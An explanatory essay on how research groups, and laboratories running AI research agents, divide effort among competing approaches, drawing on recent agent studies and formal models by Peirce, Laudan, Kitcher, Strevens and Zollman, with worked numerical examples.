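# How people and AI should share the choice of research directions

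## What exactly is being divided between people and AI?

Any group that does research has to decide which approaches to a problem to try, how much time and money each one deserves, and when to give one up. Philosophers of science use the term "division of cognitive labor" for the way a group spreads its effort over approaches. Philosophers and economists have built formal models of how a community should divide this labor, mostly with human researchers in mind. AI systems now propose, rank and carry out research too, so a laboratory has to decide which parts of these decisions to hand to AI.

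A research direction is a line of work that a group could continue, set aside or drop. When a project has several open at once, each is called a branch.

In a project at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave an open problem to nine research agents. A research agent is an AI model that reads papers, writes code, runs experiments, analyzes the results and works out what to try next, with little human input. The problem was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, which stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97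 in five days, working for a total of 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

Each agent began from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, gives the examples of using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and reweighting the training data.

Suppose a smaller team takes on this problem with 300 agent-hours, about $6,600 at the project's rate of $22 an hour, and could try three approaches. It could reweight the data so that doubtful answers from the weak teacher count for less. It could try self-training, in which the strong model learns from its own predictions. Or it could search the strong model's internal activity for signs of which answers are true. The budget would not cover a thorough attempt at all three.

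### Five tasks

What happens to those 300 hours depends on five tasks that are easy to run together:

- proposing branches, since someone has to think of reweighting the data before anyone can weigh it up;
- estimating prospects, meaning how likely each branch is to raise the score and by how much (researchers call skill at this, before any results exist, research taste);
- allocating effort, for instance 100 hours to each branch or all 300 to the favorite;
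- carrying out the work, from writing the code to measuring the result;
- stopping, or pruning, which means withdrawing effort from a branch so that it can go elsewhere.

Decision authority is the right to choose which branch gets resources, as distinct from giving advice about it. Stopping a branch is arguably just allocating it no more resources, but it is worth treating separately because it happens after some results are in and requires judging whether a disappointing branch has failed or only started badly.

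A person or an AI system can do any one of these tasks without doing the others. In the Anthropic project, people picked the problem, the score and the nine starting points, and the agents did nearly everything after that. A second team of agents, run without the starting points, quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though it still scored almost three times the human result. This is one comparison between two teams, but it suggests that even a vague human proposal can greatly affect how much progress agents make.

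Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, separated the tasks further. Six models each worked on seven recent papers on language processing twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies of the same model. In each run, the model proposed five small experiments, estimated each one's probability of passing a preset threshold, and ranked them. One of the 84 runs produced no proposals, which left 415 experiments. The rankings did not affect how computing time was allocated, because a separate AI system attempted every experiment, with at most 45 minutes of computing for each. AI therefore proposed the experiments, estimated their chances and carried them out, while a rule written by a person determined allocation and stopping.

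In other systems, a setting largely determines whether a person or the AI chooses what to pursue. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests one hypothesis per round. Between rounds, an agent drafts candidates for the next hypothesis, and a scientist selects one, edits it or replaces it. In autonomous mode, the system pursues its own proposal. The team tried both modes on predicting how mutations change what a protein does. The median rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements was 0.551 with a scientist steering and 0.531 without, and the steered version did better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. The team ran each mode only once, so the gap may be due more to that scientist's particular suggestion, to model the effects of mutations directly, than to human steering in general.

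Deciding when to stop a line of research can also be a separate role. *Iteris* (2026) describes a system for computational mathematics in which a review agent may recommend retiring a branch, while a separate planning agent chooses the next step. *HLER* (2026), a pipeline for empirical economics, leaves people to select the hypotheses and decide whether a draft paper deserves more work. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which studies navigation for a four-legged robot, agents run the experiments, but a program that encodes one researcher's taste makes every decision about direction. The agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) have no coordinator. They read a shared record of results, post proposals to a forum, criticize one another's proposals before running any experiments, and form teams around the hypotheses that survive.

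Adam, a robot scientist that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) dates to 2004–2009, generated hypotheses in yeast genetics and chose which experiments to run, inside a search space that people had supplied. People have since given machines larger spaces to search. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people gave an agent only a broad area, described in one or two sentences, and in all five runs it formulated its own question and carried it through to a revised paper. The choice of area still had a large effect. During development, changing one sentence of the instructions moved the agent's topics from computer caches and document retrieval to societal problems.

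These are all purpose-built demonstrations, whereas *Atria Dawn* (2026) examines everyday practice. The developers of the language model of that name reviewed 769 task records from 56 people who had worked on it. AI took part in 96.5% of the tasks for which the records made clear whether it had. In decisions about methods, AI proposed the option 64.6% of the time, and people made the final choice 85.5% of the time. For goals and scope, people made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions. These figures come from one project, but they are consistent with a risk assessment that Kanke cites, in which the evaluation group METR found no evidence that four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

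A clearly defined division of decisions between people and AI can still be unclear in practice. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that no one can see whether a person really chose a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first. A researcher who always takes the top-ranked hypothesis has decision authority in name only, because the AI's ranking determines the choice.

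### Working on an idea without believing it

Estimating an idea's prospects is different from asking whether it is true. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the classic reason in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901). Disproving a single hypothesis, he wrote, can take several able people their whole working lives, and the supply of possible hypotheses may be endless. He advised starting with the simplest, partly because a simple hypothesis takes the least work to eliminate if it is wrong.

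Two years later, in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce went further and argued that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, the quick one should go first "even if its apparent likelihood is a good deal less". Suppose the quick hypothesis has a 20% chance of being right and takes three days to test, while the slow one has a 50% chance and takes thirty days. A researcher who starts with the quick one, and tests the other only if it fails, spends 3 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 days on average. Starting with the slow one takes 30 + 0.5 × 3 = 31.5 days. The researcher can therefore test the less likely hypothesis first while still believing the other is more likely. In Peirce's view, selecting a hypothesis only places it "upon our docket of cases to be tried", without committing the researcher to anything.

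The philosopher Larry Laudan later drew the distinction in the terms the field still uses (Duerr and Fischer, 2025, *Rationally warranted promise*). Accepting a theory means holding that the evidence justifies treating it as true. Researchers pursue a theory when they state it precisely, work out its consequences and test it because it is worth investigating. They can do this without believing the theory or even thinking it probable. For example, physicists still study the Ising model of magnetism, although they know it grossly distorts real magnets.

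Whether an idea is true and whether it is worth pursuing are different questions, so they call for different reasons. A loose analogy is weak evidence that an idea is true, but it can be a good reason to spend a week on it. Duerr and Fischer propose weighing what a project might teach, and how likely it is to teach it, against the resources it would need. The choice is simple if two projects differ only in expected gain or only in the resources they need. Usually they differ in both, and Duerr and Fischer acknowledge that scientists then have to rely on reasoned judgment, since the comparison rarely reduces to a calculation.

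"Gain" here includes what a team learns from failure. From the 1980s until the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists expected to learn something important from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the particle or ruled it out. Similarly, if the interpretability branch fails, the team may learn that the strong model's internal activity holds no usable signal, and avoid repeating the attempt.

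Laudan also suggested that it is rational to pursue the research tradition with the highest rate of progress, measured by how effectively its theories have solved problems over time. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticized this rule with the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing in mind. The rule may work for one person, but it is awkward for a community, because researchers who all follow it and agree about the rates of progress will all work on the same thing.

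### Spreading a group's bets

The 300-hour budget shows why that can be a mistake. Suppose everyone on the team agrees on these chances of solving the problem, which are again invented. Reweighting the data has a 40% chance with 100 hours, 46% with 200 and 50% with 300. The gains shrink because the team would try the best variants first. With 100 hours, self-training has a 30% chance and interpretability has a 15% chance.

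Every member's best guess is reweighting, and putting all 300 hours there gives the team a 50% chance of success. Moving 100 of those hours to self-training raises the chance to 1 − 0.54 × 0.70, or about 62%. Giving each of the three branches 100 hours raises it to 1 − 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.85, or about 64%. So the team should fund the interpretability branch even though every member thinks it will probably fail, because the team needs the set of branches most likely to contain one that works, rather than the single branch most likely to work, which is what each member was asked to pick.

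The arithmetic assumes that one success is enough, that each extra hour on the favorite helps less than the one before (the philosopher Philip Kitcher built a general model of this trade-off), and that the branches fail independently. The last assumption is the least secure. If the weak teacher's answers are too noisy for any method to use, all three branches fail together and spreading the hours helps much less.

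Estimates can also be wrong, which is another reason to fund an unpopular branch. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, so a budget based strictly on those expectations would have missed some working methods. They don't say how many of the doubtful directions did fail, so we can't tell from this how good their judgment was.

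The organization theorist James March gave the two uses of effort their standard names in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploration is trying options whose value is uncertain, and exploitation is working on the option that looks best now. A group that only explores collects half-developed ideas without getting good at any of them, while a group that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method.

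March thought that organizations tend toward exploitation because its rewards come sooner, are more certain, and are closer to whoever made the decision. Practice strengthens this tendency. Each hour a team spends on reweighting makes it better at reweighting, so another hour there seems more worthwhile than an hour on something unfamiliar. A team can become so skilled at an inferior method that it never gives a better one a fair test.

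He also built a simulation of how a group can lose knowledge by agreeing too fast. Reality consists of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about these facts, some of them blank, and the organization keeps a shared code of beliefs that starts blank. In each period, wherever the code contains a belief that a person disagrees with, that person adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁. The code moves toward the majority view among the people whose beliefs are currently more accurate than the code, at a speed set by *p*₂. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, whether or not it is right.

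In the simulation, the organization knew the most in the end when the code learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt it. Each person gains by copying the code, because it is closer to the truth than the average member is. But the code can improve only by learning from people who differ from it, and if everyone copies it quickly, no such people remain. Nobody in the simulation runs experiments, and all the available knowledge is already in the members' starting beliefs. The result is therefore much more relevant to how fast people should adopt the code than to how long they should keep testing a branch that looks weak.

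## How should effort be split when the prospects of each approach are known?

In the 1780s, chemists had two rival theories of burning. The older one held that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry explained burning by oxygen. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that the evidence favored the phlogiston theory by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on April 23, 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the two numbers. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch as soon as they hear the result. Each chemist would be responding sensibly to the evidence, but anyone in charge of chemistry as a whole would have wanted people working on both theories, both before and after the experiment.

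Kitcher thinks Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it doesn't go far enough to solve this. It allows chemists to all believe one theory while some of them pursue the other. But a chemist who cares only about ending up with true beliefs still has reason to pursue the likelier theory, because work on a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. The chemist has a reason to work on the less likely one only when considering what everybody else is doing.

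### What one more worker adds

Kitcher describes each approach by a curve, now usually called a success function, which gives the chance that the approach yields the answer when *n* people work on it. The chance is zero with no workers, rises with each added worker, and levels off at a ceiling, because even unlimited labor can't make a wrong approach succeed. In the simplest case, each added worker raises the chance by less than the one before, just as the extra hours spent on reweighting brought diminishing returns.

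Suppose eleven researchers have two approaches to a problem, and at most one of them is right. Approach A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3, which leaves a 0.1 chance that neither is. Each person working on the right approach has an independent 50% chance of finding the answer, so *n* people find it with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. With *n* people on A and the other 11 − *n* on B, the group's chance of success is

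0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5¹¹⁻ⁿ).

The best split comes from asking how much each additional person would add to that total.

| Worker joining the approach | Added chance on A | Added chance on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3000 | 0.1500 |
| 2nd | 0.1500 | 0.0750 |
| 3rd | 0.0750 | 0.0375 |
| 4th | 0.0375 | 0.0188 |
| 5th | 0.0188 | 0.0094 |
| 6th | 0.0094 | 0.0047 |
| 7th | 0.0047 | 0.0023 |

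The first person should go to A, where they add 0.30 to the group's probability of success. The next adds 0.15 on either approach. Sending each person wherever they add most puts six people on A and five on B, and the last person on each approach adds the same 0.0094. Moving anyone across would lose 0.0094 and gain only 0.0047. This is the rule of equal marginal returns, which divides people so that the last one on each approach adds the same amount, or as close to it as whole people allow. The group then succeeds with probability 0.591 + 0.291 ≈ 0.881, compared with 0.600 if all eleven worked on A.

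Kitcher derives a formula for curves of this shape. If the chance of success with *n* workers is *p*(1 − *e*⁻ᵏⁿ), where *p* is the ceiling and *k* measures how quickly an approach responds to effort, then out of *N* workers the better approach should get

*n* = *N*/2 + (ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*.

Here *k* is ln 2, and the formula gives 5.5 + 0.5 = 6. A is twice as likely to be right as B, yet it should get only one more worker, whether the group has 11 people or 101. Large groups should split almost evenly because they soon run out of useful work on the likelier approach. Even if A had a 0.9 chance and B only 0.05, the sixth person to join would add more on B than on A.

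Concentrating is still sometimes right. Some approaches achieve little until they have a critical mass of people, and if the whole workforce is barely enough to bring one approach to its ceiling, then by Kitcher's calculation everyone should work on the better one. Urgency also matters. Kitcher considers two theories, one of which must be true, with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. A community that puts everyone on one theory gains *U* if it is true and loses *U* if it is false. A community that divides gains a smaller amount *u* if the true theory overcomes its problems, which happens with probability *p*, and otherwise gains nothing. If there are enough people to give both theories a full trial, dividing is better when *pu* > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*U*. For example, if *U* = 10, *u* = 5 and *p* = 0.7, then *pu* is 3.5, so the community should divide when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which make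 the right-hand side 2, and concentrate when they are 0.9 and 0.1, which make it 8.

### Why selfish scientists can divide the work better

Researchers who each want to be on the approach most likely to yield the truth all choose A, which leaves no one on B. They still choose A if they can see where their colleagues are and compare each approach's total chance of success with themselves included. One person on A already gives it a 0.30 chance, and B could never reach 0.30 with any number of people. In Kitcher's story, chemists all use the more promising method for finding a molecule's structure, but only the other method could find it, and "they are still working on the problem."

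Kitcher also considers selfish chemists who each want to win a prize. He assumes that if an approach succeeds, everyone working on it is equally likely to win, which gives each the same expected reward as splitting the prize equally. Each chemist's expected share therefore falls as more people join an approach. If all eleven work on A, each expects 0.600/11, or about 0.055, of the prize. A chemist who moves to B alone expects 0.150, so people start to leave A.

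They don't stop at the best split, six on A and five on B, where each person on A expects 0.098 and each person on B expects 0.058. Someone who moves from B to A becomes the seventh person there and expects 0.085. The mover gains even though the group's chance of success falls, because most of what the mover expects to collect comes out of the shares of the six already there. At seven and four, a person on B expects 0.070 and could get 0.075 by switching, so one more moves. At eight and three, nobody else moves, because people on A expect 0.075 and would get 0.070 on B, while people on B expect 0.088 and would get 0.067 on A. The group then succeeds with probability 0.598 + 0.263, or 0.860. The greedy group thus recovers most of the chance of success that the truth-seekers lost, though it still has somewhat too many people on A.

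For approaches that respond quickly to effort, Kitcher shows that egoists settle near *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂), in proportion to the chances of success. In this example, that would put 7.3 people on A. In a group of 101, it would put about 67 on A, where the best number is 51. The gap between the egoists' split and the best one widens as the group grows, but it matters less and less, because the 34 people left on B are more than enough to find whatever B can yield.

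Self-interest fails more seriously when approaches need a critical mass. In an example with the same eleven people and the same ceilings, success now follows Kitcher's S-shaped curve, and an approach needs four people to reach its ceiling. One person on B has only a 0.047 chance of the prize, less than the 0.055 from staying on A, so nobody leaves and the group's chance of success stays at 0.600. Two people who moved together would each have a 0.075 chance. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move several people at once, so on his account a little local autocracy makes the wider community more flexible.

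### Paying for contributions or for coming first

Scientists usually give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and none to a rival who makes it a week later. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains this priority rule by treating any reward scheme as a way to distribute resources among research programs. The rule suits cases where a second success adds little to the first, as when two laboratories find the same structure.

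Strevens compares it with a scheme he calls Marge. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes Marge as rewarding scientists according to how much each raises their own project's chance of success. In the eleven-person example, it produces a split of exactly six and five. The newcomer who spoiled that split was being rewarded partly for other people's work, whereas Marge rewards a seventh person only for the 0.0047 they add to the project's chance of success.

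Marge does worse when both approaches can succeed. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider consider a community of 100 people split between two programs. The first program succeeds with probability *n*/(*n* + 10) if *n* people work on it, and the second with probability *m*/(*m* + 50) if *m* people work on it. The best split is 70 and 30, which gives a 92.2% chance that at least one program succeeds. Marge would lead to a split of 39 and 61, which gives a 90.8% chance, slightly less than the 90.9% from putting all 100 people on the first program. At the best split, the first program succeeds seven times in eight, so seven in eight of the second program's successes are redundant, but Marge still rewards them in full.

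The priority rule gives no credit to a program that succeeds second. Suppose members of the winning program divide the credit according to their contributions, as Strevens assumes. If each program is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the community settles at about 43 and 57, with a 91.2% chance of success. If the first program always wins such races, it settles at about 82 and 18, with a 92.0% chance. Both results beat Marge, by a margin that depends on the programs' relative speed. None of these schemes is best for every problem. For example, sharing the credit for every success equally gives exactly 70 and 30 with these curves, but it overcrowded the favorite in the smaller example.

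### Where credit sends people to the wrong place

All of this depends on researchers getting less from a project when others choose it too. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018) considers what happens if everyone who succeeds gets full credit, however many others succeed. If there are as many projects as researchers, every project is certain to work, and one is slightly more important than the rest, everyone picks that one. The community then completes a single project when it could have completed them all. The full-credit assumption is plausible, because Carmon and colleagues note that when two groups publish close results at nearly the same time, later papers tend to cite both, so neither loses half its credit.

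Kitcher also assumes that scientists have no better work to do elsewhere. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016), scientists have to leave other work and pay a fixed cost to join a race. In one example, three scholars consider trying to decode an ancient inscription. Alice has 10 units of "scientific capital" (skill, staff and money), Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. With the prize and costs that Bergstrom and colleagues choose, a scholar's expected payoff is 15 times their share of the capital in the race, minus 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Bob expects to gain 1. Carol would hold 4 of 19 units and expect to lose 0.84, so she stays out, and the expected time to a solution is 0.33 instead of 0.26. Whether that is a loss depends on how much anyone needs the inscription decoded quickly, which Carol's expected payoff may not reflect. Bergstrom and colleagues also find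 that letting researchers publish partial results, which most scientists think speeds things up, can delay a solution because some researchers will collect credit for the easy stages and leave before the hard one.

Credit affects how people work as well as which projects they choose. In the model in Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom*, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, who rush for fear of losing, so the projects with the most potential produce the lowest-quality work. Rubin and Schneider add that news of a discovery travels through networks of acquaintances, which favors people who are already well connected. In their simulation, new scientists choose a program partly by how often people from their own social group have recently received credit there, and a community that starts at the ideal 70/30 split soon drifts away from it.

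Ambition is useful in Kitcher's story only because it gives people a reason to avoid a crowd, which doesn't make pure ambition the best motive. Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, models researchers who trade off a project's impact, chance of success and speed, and finds that those who maximize credit don't form particularly effective communities. Zollman (2018), in *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science*, compares scientists who want truth, credit or both, and concludes that wanting both is best in many but not all situations.

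### If scientists don't know the odds

To calculate the reward for joining a project, a scientist must know how many people are already on it and how its chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that scientists usually know either, and they ran simulations to see how much this ignorance matters. They scattered 500 simulated scientists over a surface, with greater distance representing less communication, and had them choose between an easier and a harder project under the Marge reward scheme. When all the scientists could see one another's choices, the model behaved as Strevens's does. In small communities everyone chose the easier project, and in larger ones more and more scientists chose the harder project as the easier one filled up.

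Muldoon and Weisberg then reduced how far each scientist could see. A scientist needed a radius of about 24 units to see everyone. At 12 units or less, most scientists wrongly chose the easier project, and below 7 units none worked on the harder one. The eleven-person example shows why. A worker who can't see any colleagues compares being first on A, worth 0.30, with being first on B, worth 0.15. All eleven make this comparison and choose A, even under a scheme that would otherwise lead them to the best split.

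Disagreement about the curves did less harm. When the scientists' beliefs about each project's difficulty varied around the true value, between 1% and 7% of them ended up on the wrong project, rising to nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. In a community of only 50, about 17% did, with too many choosing the harder project. When scientists had both poor sight and varied beliefs, the two errors partly canceled at some distances, because a few scientists underestimated the difficulty of the neglected project and joined it.

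Muldoon and Weisberg also question whether the probabilities mean anything. They argue that phlogiston chemistry was never going to explain chemical reactions, so its real chance of success was zero, and any number between zero and one must be somebody's opinion. Kitcher's paper contains the beginnings of a reply. He defines the chance of success relative to what the community knows, and suggests estimating it from a method's record on similar problems. He also says that scientists have a rough sense of when too many people are using one method, and that his precise numbers idealize this sense as philosophers of science idealize ordinary judgments of evidence. This seems right for finding the structure of one more molecule, but much less convincing for a problem unlike any that anyone has solved, which is where the choice of direction tends to matter most.

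The criticism undermines the claim that the credit system steers real scientists close to the best split. Muldoon and Weisberg think the priority rule may make matters worse by pushing even more people toward the favored approach. But the criticism doesn't weaken the case for hedging, and they agree with Kitcher that communities are often right to hedge. They would prefer models in which researchers learn which approaches are promising as they work.

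Bedessem (2018), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor: Two Missing Dimensions of the Debate*, doubts that a funding agency could use the arithmetic directly, partly because the models tend to represent science as a self-governing community and leave out how funding really works. They also leave out that research has goals at several levels, and that the value of having many approaches depends on what is under study. The published version, Bedessem (2019), concludes that the models may be of limited use for identifying good research governance. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, makes the related point that institutions inside and outside science help determine who works on what, so the split doesn't depend only on individual ambition. An agency choosing between cancer research and astronomy has no common answer whose probability of being found it could maximize.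 The arithmetic fits better where one team has one problem, a fixed budget and a clear test of success.

### When the workers are copies of one AI

A laboratory that runs many copies of an AI model on one problem comes close to that case. Kitcher asks his readers to imagine a "philosopher-monarch" who has complete control of the scientific workforce and judges the merits of theories unerringly. The laboratory has that control. It can assign six copies to A and five to B without offering them a prize, so competition for the prize doesn't shift the split toward eight and three. If B needs a critical mass of four, the laboratory can move four copies at once. It also knows where every copy is working, whereas ignorance of where others were working caused most of the harm in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations.

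If the copies choose for themselves, their choices depend heavily on what the laboratory asks them, even when they hold identical beliefs about A and B. Copies told to work on the approach most likely to be right will all choose A, like Kitcher's truth-seekers, and the group's chance of success is 0.600. Copies that choose in turn, see the earlier choices and ask where one more worker would add most will split six and five. The Anthropic agents that had no assigned starting points converged much as the first group would.

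Designers can also give the copies artificial incentives, which may be useful when no central program assigns the work. Carmon and colleagues propose a "scoop penalty", which takes points from a researcher when someone else succeeds at the same project, and they suggest it could suit "robotic researchers". When researchers have identical ability, equal sharing of credit alone can leave a community with barely half the value it could have achieved. With a suitably chosen penalty, any stable arrangement achieves at least two-thirds of that value. But if several companies run copies on the same problem, the people in charge still want to be first, and each has to decide whether to enter the race, much as Carol did.

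Unlike the monarch, the laboratory can misjudge the prospects of A and B. Copies of one model with the same information will tend to give similar estimates, and a planner could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy. In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations, the scientists' beliefs about difficulty were centered on the truth, so one person's error could offset another's. But if all the copies overrate A, asking more of them won't reveal the error, and a planner who relies on their estimate will misallocate workers across the whole group.

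The formula 1 − 0.5ⁿ also assumes that workers on the same approach succeed or fail independently. In the extreme case, all copies on the same approach make the same attempt, so six are no more likely to succeed than one. Any split that includes both approaches then succeeds with probability 0.45, compared with 0.30 for putting all eleven on A, and adding more copies raises neither probability.

Human communities get some of their variety from people who disagree. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable. A group of AI copies that share one estimate is unlikely to produce such a holdout by itself, so the planner has to assign some copies to the approach they all consider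 worse.

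## How does a community settle on the wrong approach too early?

The calculations so far have used known chances of success. Researchers usually have to discover those chances by working on an approach, so a community that abandons one after a few unlucky results may never find out how likely it was to succeed.

Medicine settled too early on the wrong cause of stomach ulcers. Early in the twentieth century, some researchers blamed stomach acid and others blamed bacteria. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and concluded that bacteria could not survive in the human stomach. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes how the study convinced the research community, which treated acid as the cause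 until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall overturned the consensus in the 1980s.

Philosophers call it premature convergence when a group settles on one approach before it has enough evidence to know that a better one was available. This can happen without anyone being careless. Palmer's study, for example, was large, and anyone who read it in 1954 had good reason to work on acid instead of bacteria.

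### A slot-machine model of science

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown success rates, where one learns about an option only by trying it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) takes a bandit model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal and applies it to scientists.

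Suppose medical researchers have an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, and a new one, which is either slightly better or slightly worse. In fact it is better. Each researcher starts with a random number between 0 and 1, which is the probability they give to the new treatment's being better. Each round then has three steps:

1. Researchers whose number is above 0.5 use the new treatment, and the rest use the old one. Each makes 1,000 trials.
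2. Everyone sees their own results and those of the colleagues they have links to.
3. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whichever hypothesis made the observed results more likely.

Results from the old treatment don't change anyone's mind, because everyone already knows how well it works. So if the new treatment is better but every researcher's confidence that it is better falls below 0.5 at the same time, nobody uses it, no further evidence about it arrives, and the community stays with the worse treatment permanently. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because people who use a new treatment that is worse keep collecting evidence against it until they stop.

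Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who start out assigning probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better than the old one. Only the last two think it is probably better, so only they try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but each of them has a 40% chance of getting a result that counts mildly against it, and there is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance that both do. If that happens and all four see both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and they all use the old treatment from then on. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, they would have stayed at about 0.56 and tried the new treatment again, which might have corrected the error.

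### Five agents, together and apart

A slightly different case shows how much pooling results can matter. Five agents have a known method that succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds 60% of the time, but they don't know the new method's success rate. Each starts with a uniform prior, so they consider every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, they estimate the rate as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), which is below one half exactly when failures outnumber successes. They all start with the new method, try it once per round, and drop it as soon as their estimate falls below one half.

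If the agents pool their results, the first round gives them five attempts to look at. They all drop the new method if it succeeds at most twice, which has probability

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317.

Now suppose each agent works alone, and let *r* be the chance that an agent ever drops the method. With probability 0.4 the first attempt fails and the agent stops. Otherwise the agent is one success ahead, and to drop the method they have to fall back to level and then fall one further. Each of those two falls also has probability *r*, so

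*r* = 0.4 + 0.6*r*².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The right one is 2/3, because a method that succeeds more often than it fails has some chance of never falling behind. The chance that all five eventually drop it is (2/3)⁵, or 0.132.

This comparison understates the risk of pooling, because 0.317 covers only the first round while 0.132 covers all rounds. If the pooling group keeps going, its chance of ever dropping the method rises to about 0.46.

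Isolated agents gain nothing from each other's success until they talk. Two-thirds of them abandon the better method, so on average 1.7 of the five keep it, compared with 2.7 when agents pool their results. Isolation helps when they compare results later. Each agent who quit did so when failures first exceeded successes by one, so four quitters together have four more failures than successes. A fifth agent who kept going for 100 attempts will typically have about 20 more successes than failures, which is enough to bring everyone back. This is the reasoning behind team designs that delay sharing.

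### Fewer links, fewer mistakes, more time

Real researchers see some of each other's results but not all of them, so Zollman compared networks that differ in who sees whose results. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbors. A wheel adds one central researcher who is linked to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everything. He ran each network 10,000 times at each of several sizes, up to roughly ten people. The cycle ended with the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle.

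He then tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, density (the share of possible links that exist) was the best predictor of success, and less dense networks succeeded more often. Having one very central person made no difference in itself. Success rates all lay between 80% and 90%, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. A small gain in reliability could therefore take much more time.

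Sparse networks do better because a run of unlucky results reaches only a few people. Zollman compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable six-person network. After disappointing results for the new treatment, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete network. When only one person was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. Good results also spread slowly through a sparse network, so its members take longer to agree.

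This resembles March's simulation, in which an organization learned most when its members were slow to adopt the shared code. But March's members only exchanged existing beliefs, whereas Zollman's researchers lose the chance to produce new evidence. David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar pattern in groups trying to solve complex problems.

### How general is the effect?

Zollman thought the cycle would beat the complete network at any setting of the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that the cycle's advantage, which they call the Zollman effect, is often too small to detect. The complete network never did better, but the cycle's advantage appeared only when the problem was hard.

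Zollman's new treatment works 50.1% of the time, and the old one 50%. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new treatment's success rate to 51%, with ten researchers, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points, and at 52.5% and above it disappeared. The reason is sampling error. If all ten researchers use the new treatment, they get 10,000 results per round, and chance typically shifts the observed success rate by about half a percentage point. That is five times the difference they need to detect when the true rate is 50.1%, so the new treatment looks worse than the old one in about 42% of such rounds. At 52.5%, the difference is five times the typical error, so this almost never happens.

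More researchers and larger samples also weaken the effect. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle reached it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Few communities would wait about a hundred times longer to avoid an error that occurs in less than 1% of runs.

The effect is strong in the five-agent example, despite the large gap between the methods (60% against 50%), because each agent makes only one attempt before deciding. If each made 20 attempts first, the probability that the pooled group drops the better method in the first round would fall from 0.317 to 0.017. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend this kind of remedy over reducing communication. They find it odd that researchers with too little data should respond by looking at less of it, when they could still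 share everything and require stronger evidence before dropping a theory.

The best number of links between group members depends partly on how much time the group has. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, simulated groups of 3 to 96 people choosing between methods that succeed 50% and 49% of the time, and stopped after 2,000 rounds. Fewer links were better only in groups of up to eight. Groups of twelve or more did best with about 35% of the possible links, because with fewer, the better method hadn't yet spread to everyone. With 10,000 rounds, the best share for large groups fell to about 20%.

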